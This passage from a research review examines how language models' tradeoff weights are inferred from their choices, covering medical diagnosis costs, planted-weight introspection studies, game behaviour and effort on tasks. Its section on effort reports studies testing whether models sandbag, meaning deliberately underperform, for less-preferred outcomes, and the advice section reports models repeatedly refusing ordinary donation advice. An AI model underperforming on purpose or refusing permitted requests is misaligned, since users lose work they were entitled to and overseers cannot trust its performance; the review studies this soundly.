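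A second explanation is that different prompts imply different facts. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may infer a user's preferences from context, which could explain why the frontier models they tested were the most sensitive to cues. We could test this explanation by telling a model exactly how much the buyer would pay for a better knife, then adding the treat cue or the routine cue. If the cue mattered only as a hint about the buyer, it should then have no effect. Similarly, GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives shrank when the question specified who would die.

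A third possibility is that context mostly changes choices that were already close. Under the logit rule, a cue worth one unit of noise raises an option's rate from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. So even a cue with a constant influence changes choice rates most near indifference. Both the purchase cues and the reports of human loss aversion had their strongest effects near indifference. But Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in the gaps between the models' scores for the two products, and a constant influence would shift those gaps equally whether or not the choice was close. Random noise alone can't explain the results either, since the purchase cues moved every model's choices in the same direction.

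Noise affects how large a context effect looks when it is expressed as an exchange rate. In Kireyev's estimates, the weight on the logarithm of price was 7.02 for GPT-5.4 and 0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. A change in wording with an effect equal to one unit of noise would therefore match a 15% change in price for GPT-5.4 and a twelvefold change for Qwen3 30B-A3B.

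## Can a model report or adopt the weights its decisions imply?

Language models can report and adopt such weights to some extent, but not reliably. Models fine-tuned on choices that followed hidden weights could later report those weights with moderate accuracy. But in a study of medical diagnosis, the costs models stated were usually a poor guide to their decisions. These results may differ largely because the researchers asked different questions. When asked to adopt particular weights, some recent models follow them closely, while others shift only partway toward them.

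### Separating beliefs from costs

A doctor who treats a patient for a disease may think the disease is likely, or may think it is unlikely but dangerous to miss. We can't tell which from the treatment alone. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore measured models' beliefs and decisions separately. They described a patient and asked the model for the probability of a disease. In a new conversation, they described the same patient and asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it couldn't make a decision, they counted that as deferring.

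The fresh conversation keeps a model from adjusting one answer to fit the other and keeps costs out of the probability question. When the researchers included costs in that question, the answers typically differed from the usual ones by 0.11 to 0.22, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 when they repeated the usual question.

Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. The expected cost of each action is then

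diagnose: (1 − p) · c_FP

rule out: p · c_FN

defer: c_defer

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed diagnosis. If deferring isn't possible, diagnosing is the better choice when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose a missed diagnosis is four times as bad as a false alarm, so their losses are 4 and 1. The model should then diagnose the illness when the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. At exactly 20%, ruling the illness out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the model can also defer with a loss of 0.4, it should rule the illness out below 10%, defer between 10% and 60%, and diagnose it above 60%.

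Real decisions don't switch cleanly at a threshold, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a logit model to the expected costs. Suppose a model that can't defer diagnoses 27% of patients when it puts their risk at 10%, and 73% when it puts their risk at 30%. The log odds of diagnosing are −1 and 1. In the logit model they equal

p · (c_FP + c_FN) − c_FP

with costs measured in units of noise. The two equations give c_FP = 2 and c_FN = 8, so the ratio is again four to one. As with any logit model, only the ratios are meaningful.

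### What a mistaken belief does to the ratio

The inferred ratio depends directly on the stated probabilities. If a model switches from ruling out a disease to diagnosing it at a stated probability t, the inferred weight on a missed diagnosis is (1 − t)/t times the weight on a false one. A model that really switches at 20% has a ratio of four to one. If its stated probability for the patients it treats as having a 20% risk is 10%, the observer would infer nine to one. If the stated probability is 40%, the observer would infer 1.5 to one.

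Random errors in the stated probabilities are less harmful because they mostly cancel. Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the median inferred ratio changed by 2.5% at most. When they used the average of five stated probabilities, the median ratio changed by less than 2%. Neither check would detect a model that always understates risk.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, had already looked for signs that the beliefs a model states aren't the ones behind its decisions. A model might assign a 30% risk to many patients but diagnose only some of them. If those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions contain information that the stated probability left out. The researchers found such gaps in medical tasks, though they were small for the strongest models.

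This test works only if losses depend solely on the action and the patient's true illness. Otherwise, as in Rohin Shah's construction, we could assign zero loss to whatever the model did for each patient, and its beliefs wouldn't matter.

### What four models' diagnoses implied

In their main study, Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 on structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They calculated how often a model's decision was the best one given the probability it stated and a set of costs. In the table, the first figure uses the costs inferred from the model's decisions, and the second uses the costs the model stated when asked about the illness in general.

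| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 82.7% / 43.0% | 77.1% / 32.5% | 70.4% / 21.5% | 98.6% / 0.0% | 82.2% / 24.2% |
| GPT-5, high | 84.3% / 81.5% | 60.8% / 64.4% | 73.3% / 46.0% | 80.0% / 40.0% | 74.6% / 58.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.5% / 47.0% | 60.3% / 66.0% | 60.1% / 64.0% | 75.2% / 42.0% | 61.3% / 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.5% / 64.0% | 62.5% / 32.5% | 61.1% / 34.5% | 93.4% / 34.0% | 73.1% / 41.2% |
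| Average | 73.0% / 58.9% | 65.2% / 48.9% | 66.2% / 41.5% | 86.8% / 29.0% | |

The inferred weights usually describe the decisions better than the weights the models report. All the models reported that a missed diagnosis is worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Asking about a specific patient instead of the illness in general raised Llama's average match to 60.4% but lowered DeepSeek's to 32.4%.

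However, for colic and fever, Llama's general self-reports matched its decisions better than the inferred costs did. The same was true of GPT-5 with high reasoning for colic. This can happen even though the costs were fitted to those decisions, because the logit method maximizes the probability of the observed decisions rather than the number of correct predictions. When even the fitted costs predict only 60% of decisions correctly, a single set of costs may not describe the model well.

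The highest scores are also less informative than they look. Yamin and colleagues report that some models almost always deferred in some settings. Any low enough cost of deferring would perfectly match the decisions of a model that always defers, so a perfect score would give almost no information about how the model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms. This may explain GPT-5's result on diabetes, where the inferred costs matched 98.6% of decisions and the stated costs matched none.

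The wording of the questions could explain part of the gap between stated and inferred costs. The self-report question asked what the costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions, not what costs the model had used. The decision question asked whether the patient was "likely" to have the illness. A model that takes "likely" to mean a probability above 50% will appear to give missed diagnoses and false alarms equal weight, even if it assigns a far higher cost to missing an illness. Similarly, a model that says it can't decide may only mean that it has too little information, not that it would accept a small cost to avoid deciding.

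The models' inferred costs also changed when the researchers added a probability to the decision question, even when it was the model's own earlier estimate and so gave it no new information about the patient. Models deferred less, as if they now assigned a higher cost to deferring. Their decisions also became much more consistent, with the match to the newly inferred costs rising to between 85% and 100%. A model's costs can therefore be nearly constant across patients under one wording and still differ from its costs under another.

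### Telling a model which costs to use

Yamin and colleagues next stated a set of costs in the decision question and inferred the costs again from the new decisions. The inferred ratios usually moved toward the requested ones, but how far they moved varied:

- GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land close to the target, meaning between 80% and 120% of the way there.
- GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to stop short.
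- Llama was the most likely to overshoot.
- DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

If the inferred tradeoff weights are a real feature of a model, they should predict how much the model would benefit from an instruction to change them. To test this, the researchers simulated a decision-maker that kept the model's beliefs but replaced the inferred weights with each requested set. The simulated and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56, so the forecasts explained about 31% of the variation. When the simulation instead used the weights inferred after the instruction, the correlation rose to 0.91. This suggests that the forecasts erred mainly because models only partly adopted the requested weights, although the second simulation isn't a forecast, since it uses the decisions it is supposed to explain.

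When the researchers gave the models accurate probabilities, the models' tradeoffs changed along with their beliefs. Simulations that held the costs fixed therefore failed to predict how much the models would improve. The correlation between simulated and actual improvements was −0.26 with fixed costs, and 0.75 with the costs inferred after the models received the probabilities.

Newer models do better on a simpler task. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked six models whether to send patients to an emergency department, using 1,248 versions of written cases. They told the models in plain language how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios even with minimal reasoning, and the DeepSeek V4 models did so over most of the range when they could reason.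 Without reasoning, the ratios implied by the decisions of the DeepSeek models and GPT-5-mini hardly changed. The implied ratios for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always shifted in the right direction, but not far enough, especially at the extremes. With no instruction, the implied ratios varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model.

Even a model that adopts the requested ratio exactly can produce the wrong tradeoff for patients. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 10% chance didn't happen 10% of the time. Suppose a hospital asks for a ratio of nine to one, and the model correctly refers everyone whose risk it puts above 10%. If patients it puts at 10% actually have a 30% risk, the hospital gets a ratio of about 2.3 to one. The researchers suggest setting the threshold from a sample of cases that local doctors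 have reviewed. This corrects for the poor calibration as long as the model ranks patients well.

Small models need training to follow stated costs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models problems with two possible actions and explicit costs. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Those probabilities also differed by 0.16 to 0.24, beyond sampling noise, from the ones the models gave before seeing any costs.

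The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the actions those probabilities implied. This made the models more consistent. The improvement carried over to new subjects, such as from finance to medicine, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When training left out a whole type of presentation, such as bets and trades, models that answered without reasoning still made the wrong choice 16% to 43% of the time. They may have learned how to handle particular kinds of question more than a general rule for weighing costs.

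When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs they had been given in only 11% to 43% of cases, and a model that doesn't detect a missing cost will in effect supply its own. After training, five of the six models identified the given costs correctly at least 93% of the time.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model directly to make a particular tradeoff, as Buchanan and Foster did with attitudes to risk. Giving a model a persona is another way to shift its tradeoff weights, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences in games separately for each persona.

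### Planting weights and asking about them

In the medical study, nobody knew the models' true tradeoff weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by setting the weights themselves. They invented 100 shoppers, each buying one kind of product. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a condo. Each product had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per shopper that followed these weights, but never included the weights in the training data.

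They then estimated the weights the models had learned from new choices. In separate conversations, they showed the models a pair of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without letting them state a choice. These are the correlations:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
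| Learned weights and reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned and reported weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row rules out common sense as the explanation. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model couldn't guess his weights from what most people like. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

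These correlations are too low to give precise exchange rates. Weights drawn evenly from −100 to 100 have a standard deviation of 58. If the learned weights are spread out in the same way, a weight predicted from a report would typically be off by about 49 points at a correlation of 0.54, and 38 points at 0.75. Even after the extra training, an attribute with a predicted weight of 60 could easily have a learned weight of 22 or 98. Some of this error may come from the weights estimated from choices, which are also imperfect.

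Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models and followed the reports during training. Qwen3 32B learned to choose correctly long before it could report its weights:

| Point in training | Planted and learned weights | Learned and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

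The model never saw an example of a correct report. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report, and for two of them the reported weights correlated negatively with the learned ones. A bad report is therefore no evidence that a model lacks consistent weights. The delay may be specific to Qwen, since it didn't appear in Gemma 4. It was also much smaller when Qwen could reason before answering.

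The difference seems to depend on where in its stack of layers a model stores what it has learned. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training layer by layer, they found that the later version of Qwen relied on changes five or six layers earlier than the version that reported badly did. Qwen3 14B reported much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers instead of all 40. They suspect that the tradeoff weights have to be stored early enough for the parts of the model that put knowledge into words to use them.

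Researchers may be able to check a model's reports without knowing the right answer. Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each part of the added training contributed to a model's choices and to its reports, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, similarity averaged 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. The two groups overlapped, so the method can't yet show whether an individual model's report is accurate.

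### Why the two designs disagree

The planted-weights experiments asked models how they were weighting the attributes, while the medical study asked what the costs should be. A model could answer the second question correctly and still be wrong about its own decisions, as a doctor can know the guidelines and not follow them. The medical question is also easier because it is widely accepted that missing an illness is worse than a false alarm, whereas there is no accepted view of how much weight Macbeth should give to ceilings.

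The two designs also score reports differently. Suppose a model's decisions imply cost ratios of 1, 2 and 3 for three illnesses, and it reports 4, 8 and 12. The reported and implied ratios correlate perfectly. But for the first illness, the reported ratio implies a threshold of 20%, while the model acts on one of 50%, so the report mispredicts the model's decision for every patient between those thresholds. This kind of exaggeration, which is the error Yamin and colleagues found, doesn't lower the correlation.

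Finally, the planted weights were easier to report. They applied to attributes printed in the question, so the choice did not also depend on a hidden belief, and training had kept the weights constant. In the medical study, the costs changed when the question included a probability, so a report that was accurate for one wording would have been wrong for the other.

### Models whose weights nobody chose

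Most models acquire their tradeoffs without anyone choosing them. The medical study examined such models, so it had no known true weights to check its results against. When a model's stated weight differs from the inferred one, the stated weight may be wrong, or the inference may be wrong because of a distorted belief or how "likely" was interpreted. The study can show only which of the two better predicts the model's decisions.

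In the planted-weights experiments, researchers can check a model's reports against known weights, but the results show only that training can produce accurate reports. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the work by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in this area, but point out that fine-tuning may have taught the models facts about their own preferences, which the models then recalled without observing how they made any decision. A recalled fact may be enough for someone who only wants to know the weights, but it could go out of date if later training changed the model's choices and not its description of them.

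Plunkett and colleagues also tested weights that nobody had planted, by inventing 100 new shoppers and letting the models guess what each would want. After the training on reports, the correlation between the weights in the models' choices and the weights they reported rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Practice at reporting known weights therefore seems to improve reports of unknown ones. But common sense could explain some of this agreement, since a model that thinks most people like quiet apartments can use that idea both to choose and to report. Researchers could check by asking a different model to guess the weights. If its guesses were just as accurate, the first model's reports would add no information about its weights.

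Researchers could also combine the two designs. They would train a model to diagnose patients using a known ratio between the costs of its errors, infer that ratio from its beliefs and decisions, and ask it how heavily it had weighted each error. If the inference recovered the known ratio and the model's report didn't, researchers would have more reason to think the report is wrong when the two disagree in a model whose cost ratio nobody chose.

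## Do weights inferred in one setting predict behavior in another?

Weights inferred in one setting predict behavior well in very similar settings and often badly in others. A language model's choices between outcomes predict its choices between new pairs of the same outcomes, and its opinions about who does the most good predict its advice on donations. But weights from economists' questionnaires poorly predicted how models played simple games. Models also didn't write better when good writing would bring about an outcome they preferred.

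Weights inferred in one setting can fail to predict behavior in another for two reasons. The weights may differ between the settings, as with the delivery robot that accepts longer detours for safety at night than by day. Or the weights may be the same but have no influence on the behavior in question, as when the robot's tradeoff between distance and risk is used to predict how neatly it stacks parcels.

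### Unseen pairs of the same kind

The easiest test is to predict the model's choices between new pairs of outcomes, when it has already compared each outcome with others. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, estimated utilities for seven language models with the Thurstone method that Mazeika and colleagues used. The four kinds of outcome were saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and adopting political policies. Zhou and Ackerman set aside 5% of the pairs of each kind before fitting. The fitted utilities predicted the models' choices on these pairs 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model and kind of outcome.

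Many of these pairs were easy to predict without knowing much about the model. For every model, the three highest-ranked outcomes involving religion saved 1,000 people and the three lowest saved one. If six religions were combined with 20 group sizes to make 120 outcomes, about 96% of the pairs would differ in group size, so always guessing that the model prefers to save more people could be right almost every time. Accuracy was highest for religion, at 98.6%, but this is weak evidence about the exchange rates between religions, which depend on the few close comparisons between a smaller group of one religion and a larger group of another.

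Even perfect accuracy on unseen pairs wouldn't show that the utilities apply elsewhere. Suppose that the utility of outcome x under question format f is

U_f(x) = U(x) + D_f(x)

where U(x) is the same in every format, and D_f(x) is an effect of the format, such as a preference for outcomes that sound like good news. Choices in one format reveal only the sum of the two, and unseen pairs in that format test only the sum. If the two parts have equal variance, and the format effects are independent of each other and of U(x), utilities from two formats will have a correlation of only 0.5. Yet each set could predict every choice in its own format. If the format effects have a quarter of the variance of U(x), the correlation is 0.8.

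Free-form answers differ more from the setting in which the utilities were fitted. In these answers, the largest models in Mazeika and colleagues' study named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Researchers can also look for a preference inside the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes linear probes that predict which of two tasks Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B will choose from the models' internal activity. One direction in this activity tracked the models' preferences as they shifted across prompts and situations. A model may therefore represent its preferences the same way in many settings even though the preferences change.

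### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences predict the advice they give users. They asked five unnamed frontier models to compare 72 possible donation recipients by their positive impact on the world, and used the answers to build a ranking for each model. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked the model which of two recipients to donate to. The rankings from this advice correlated with the original ones at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the amounts the models suggested correlated with the original rankings at 0.80 to 0.91.

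Asking a model about impact is nearly the same as asking it where to donate, because most people think that donations should go where they do the most good. The user with $100,000 even asked the model to give more to the more useful recipients. The results are therefore good evidence that the models have stable opinions about impact. They are weaker evidence about exchange rates, which a rank correlation doesn't test.

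The results for refusals are more surprising, because the original questions had nothing to do with refusing. When Slama and colleagues did not discourage refusals, the models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers asked again up to 100 times. All five models tended to need more attempts for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

The low rankings may not have caused the refusals. Controversy about a recipient might both lower its ranking and make a model cautious. The reasons that models gave fit this explanation. For three of the models, 27% to 30% of refusals about the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients cited a need to stay neutral, compared with 1% to 2% for the highest-ranked quarter. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing equally controversial recipients with different ranks.

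### A model of preferences and mistakes

Games are a harder test, because a player's move depends on its plans and mistakes as well as its preferences. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate all of these together. They call their method the Preference-Behavior Model. It gives each outcome the utility

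U = (w_m[(1 − a)X + aY] − w_q|X − Y| + w_eE) / 10

Here X is the number of tokens the player ends up with, Y is the number its partner ends up with, and E measures the effect on the environment. The three weights apply to material payoffs (w_m), inequality (w_q) and the environment (w_e), and their absolute values add up to 1. The altruism share a divides the material weight between the two players. A negative w_q means the player likes inequality. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player gets per round, only sets the units.

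The value of one environmental unit in tokens is again a ratio of weights, w_e/w_m.

Five more parameters describe how the player turns its preferences into moves:

- The precision β is the inverse of the noise in the logit choice rule.
- The discount factor δ reduces the value of later rounds.
- The short-planning rate ω is the probability that the player considers only the current round.
- The repetition bias b makes the player more likely to repeat its last move, or less likely if it is negative.
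- The lapse rate ε is the probability of choosing completely at random.

Each player can pick any number from 0 to 10, so the probability of a move is

P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε/11

P_full comes from a player that plans to the end of the game, and P_one from a player that considers only the current round. Both players follow the logit rule, with b added to the score of the previous move.

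These parameters have to be estimated together with the weights because they can explain the same behavior. Suppose a player could give up four tokens now to gain six environmental units in the next round, and refuses. If it cares only about its own tokens and the environment, and makes no random mistakes, its refusal implies the following:

| Assumption about the player | Value of one environmental unit |
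|---|---|
| Plans ahead without discounting | Less than 0.67 tokens |
| Plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.5 | Less than 1.33 tokens |
| Considers only the current round | Could be anything |

Abels and colleagues use Bayesian inference to find a range of weights, allowing for every plausible combination of the other parameters, because an observer who picked one assumption in advance would be too confident in the result. Their experiments also help separate the explanations. The games last from one to five rounds, and planning makes no difference in the last round, so moves there depend more directly on the weights. Repeating some games ten times helps reveal how random the moves are. The researchers acknowledge that the data may still not fully separate preferences from mistakes.

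### From questionnaires to games

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games with a computer-controlled partner, whose strategy they disclosed:

- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but also pays the partner, and it can help or harm the environment.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of their tokens if they don't contribute enough between them.
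- In the common-pool game, both players draw on a shared resource, which can collapse if they take too much.

They also gave the models 15 choice tests, most adapted from tests that economists and psychologists use with people. In some, the model divides tokens between itself and another person. In others, it chooses between tokens for itself and a donation to an environmental cause. The researchers fitted the same utility function to these choices and to the games.

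When the models were given no instructions about what to value, their weights were very different in the two settings. In the choice tests, each model valued a token for the other person about as much as a token for itself. In all three games, a token for the partner was worth almost nothing to the models. The environmental weights were also lower in the games than in the choice tests.

The researchers used the weights from the choice tests to predict moves in the last round of each game. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than the weights predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept far more and left their partner far less than predicted. Trouble planning ahead can't explain this, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

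But a model with one fixed utility function could behave this way if its utility depends on who gets the tokens. The choice tests involved another person and donations to real kinds of causes, while the games used a partner that followed a fixed rule and environmental units that were abstract numbers. A model might reasonably put more weight on a donation to an environmental charity than on points labeled as environmental. A closer comparison would give the choice tests the same scripted partner and abstract units.

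### Does telling a model what to value carry over?

Abels and colleagues also wrote 24 personas, of which 23 had specific target weights. One persona cares only about the environment, for example, and another cares equally about its own and other people's material well-being. The researchers gave the same personas to the models in every setting and compared the estimated weights with the targets:

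| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool | Choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between estimated and target weights | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Average environmental weight when the target was 1 | 0.879 | 0.985 | 0.423 | 0.945 |

The correlations are high partly because many targets were extreme, such as caring only about inequality. The models distinguished extreme targets well but often did not clearly distinguish intermediate ones. In the games, personas with a target material weight of one third averaged 0.471, and those with a target of one half averaged 0.484.

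The second row shows how much an exchange rate can vary even when the correlations are all high. If the remaining weight is all on tokens, an environmental unit is worth about 66 tokens at a weight of 0.985 and 0.7 tokens at a weight of 0.423. Different units can't explain the gap, because a player who cares only about the environment should have a weight of 1 in any units. The model may have followed the instruction less closely in the common-pool game, or the estimate may be wrong. Taking less from the pool can protect the environment and increase a player's own earnings, so the two motives are harder to tell apart.

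The departures from the targets were at least partly systematic. Letting the weights differ from the targets improved predictions of moves in new scenarios, even when the researchers also refitted all five behavioral parameters to each persona's moves. Some of the improvement could still come from the weights compensating for a motive missing from the utility function.

Weights inferred from one game predicted behavior in the other games better than the choice tests did. The researchers applied all the parameters estimated in one game to another without refitting. As a benchmark, they predicted that the model would make the best possible move for its persona's target weights. The transferred parameters predicted the model's moves at least as accurately as this benchmark in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, first game and second game. Parameters from the collective-risk game gave the best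 predictions for both other games, possibly because that game combines the costly contributions of one with the shared danger of the other.

This isn't strong evidence that the models themselves have stable weights. The predictions were averages over personas, and the prompts for both games included the same persona description, so the weights could agree only because the model followed the same instructions twice. The games also had the same currency, kinds of outcomes and scripted partners.

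### Effort on unrelated work

If preferences motivate models as they motivate people, a model should perform better when its work serves an outcome it prefers. Slama and colleagues tested this with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user asked for help in a competition and promised to donate the $1,000 prize to one of the 72 recipients.

Two models answered more accurately when the prize would go to recipients they ranked higher, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third showed the opposite pattern, but it was statistically significant only in the smaller of two sets of questions. Two others showed no clear pattern. The effects were tiny even where the correlations were high. The model with a correlation of 0.64 answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred.

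The researchers found no effect on two sets of longer tasks, GAIA (which requires tools such as web search) and Cybench (computer security puzzles). But they compared only each model's five favorite recipients with its five least favorite. If accuracy is near 50% and the runs are independent, a difference would have to be about 4 percentage points on GAIA or 7 on Cybench to reach two standard errors. They would have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

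The results also don't show whether models sandbag, meaning that they deliberately underperform. Slama and colleagues say that they didn't measure this directly.

Zhou and Ackerman ran a larger test on open-ended writing, where quality has more room to vary. Seven models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task once for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Without knowing the outcomes, three other models judged which text was better.

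The researchers also varied the prompt in other ways. These are the results for all the comparisons, leaving out ties:

| First version | Second version | First version wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" at the task | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
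| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

Offering a preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while telling the model to try hard made a difference in 25. Under the logit rule, the instruction had an effect of about 1.2 units of noise, and the upper end of the interval for the preferred outcome's effect was at most about 0.14.

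More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes were ties. With ties included, even the upper end of the interval means the preferred outcome led to the better text in only about 3 more pairs per hundred than the less preferred outcome did.

### What the controls rule out

The effort instruction improved on the texts the models wrote for the children's hospital. This shows that the models could write better, that the judges could notice, and that the models weren't already doing their best for any good cause. Texts for preferred outcomes were no better than those for the children's hospital, and Zhou and Ackerman also found that they were no better than texts for a competition with no outcome.

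Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result. A bigger difference in utility didn't reliably lead to better writing either. Each extra unit of utility multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14), and the average difference was about 2.2 units.

The researchers also ran smaller tests on other tasks. The models solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems when working for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a less preferred one and 57.3% with no incentive. These results are weaker evidence than the writing results unless some other instruction can raise the scores.

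The harmful outcomes are the most informative control, because they appeared in the same kind of prompt. The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed refusals, so the models didn't ignore what the sponsor would fund.

But this result doesn't rule out a role for utility. The researchers chose the harmful outcomes themselves and didn't estimate the models' utilities for them. Those utilities might be very low, in which case effort could depend on utility only when an outcome is bad enough. The main comparison provides weak evidence for this. In the tenth of pairs with the largest difference in utility, the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time, which is almost three standard errors above 50% if each tenth had the same number of decided pairs. But this was the highest of ten such figures, so it may be chance. Researchers could test the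 idea by estimating utilities for harmful outcomes and checking whether they predict how much worse the writing gets.

### Are preferences that don't affect effort idle?

A preference can affect choices without affecting effort. For example, a translator may always give to one charity rather than another but translate equally well for both, because the standard of the work depends on the job. A language model trained to be helpful might work the same way, with the user's request determining how well it writes. Slama and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training may explain the small effects they found on performance.

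Zhou and Ackerman's prompts may have encouraged this separation. The essay prompt told the model not to mention the sponsor and to focus only on the essay topic. This could have led the model to ignore the sponsor's plans, although the harmful outcomes still had an effect.

These utilities are therefore a poor guide to how well the models will write. Zhou and Ackerman go further and suggest that misaligned preferences of this kind aren't necessarily a safety concern. That doesn't follow for models used to choose or advise. A model that ranks people by nationality may write equally good essays whoever benefits, but still recommend the wrong charity because of that ranking.

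A better test of whether models care about these outcomes would let them give something up. For example, researchers could let a model choose between a short task that funds a less preferred outcome and a long one that funds a preferred outcome. The extra work it accepted would give an exchange rate between effort and the outcome. Unlike most forced choices, this one would affect the model's next task.

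### What should a prediction have to beat?

The scores in these studies are on different scales, so we can't compare them directly. For example, random guessing gets 50% on pairs of outcomes and a correlation of zero on rankings. Even scores on the same scale are hard to interpret without a baseline suited to the task.

One baseline is a guess that uses no weights, such as always predicting the most common move in a game or the option that saves more people. Another baseline uses a different model's weights, since models can share preferences. For example, at least five of the seven models in Zhou and Ackerman's study ranked a national ban on abortion among their three worst policies. If another model's weights predict a model's choices as well as its own weights do, the prediction depends on what the models have in common.

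The upper limit also matters. It is the score of a model fitted to the new setting and tested on data it hasn't seen. We can then calculate how much of the possible improvement the transferred weights achieve:

(transferred − baseline) / (refitted − baseline)

Suppose that always guessing the most common move is right 60% of the time, transferred weights are right 65% of the time, and a refitted model is right 80% of the time. The transferred weights then achieve only a quarter of the refitted model's improvement over always guessing the most common move.

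A baseline can also be too weak. The benchmark that Abels and colleagues used for transfer between games assumes almost no noise, with a precision of 10,000. Suppose a player cares only about its own tokens and picks a move worth 0.1 tokens less than the best one. The benchmark gives that move a probability of about e^−100. On a score that sums log probabilities, this one move lowers the total as much as about 42 moves predicted by uniform guessing among the 11 options. Almost any model that allows for mistakes would beat the benchmark on that score.

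Accuracy is a fairer measure here because it depends only on which move is most likely under the benchmark. But the transferred parameters still include the planning, repetition and lapse rates from the first game, so better accuracy may not come from the weights. A test that isolates the effect of the weights would keep the transferred behavioral parameters and compare three sets of weights: those from the first game, the persona's targets, and those estimated for a different persona.

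The same kind of check applies to forecasts of how a model will respond to instructions. Yamin and colleagues used inferred costs to predict how much new instructions would improve medical decisions, and found a correlation of 0.56. That result would be more impressive if forecasts using another model's costs did clearly worse.
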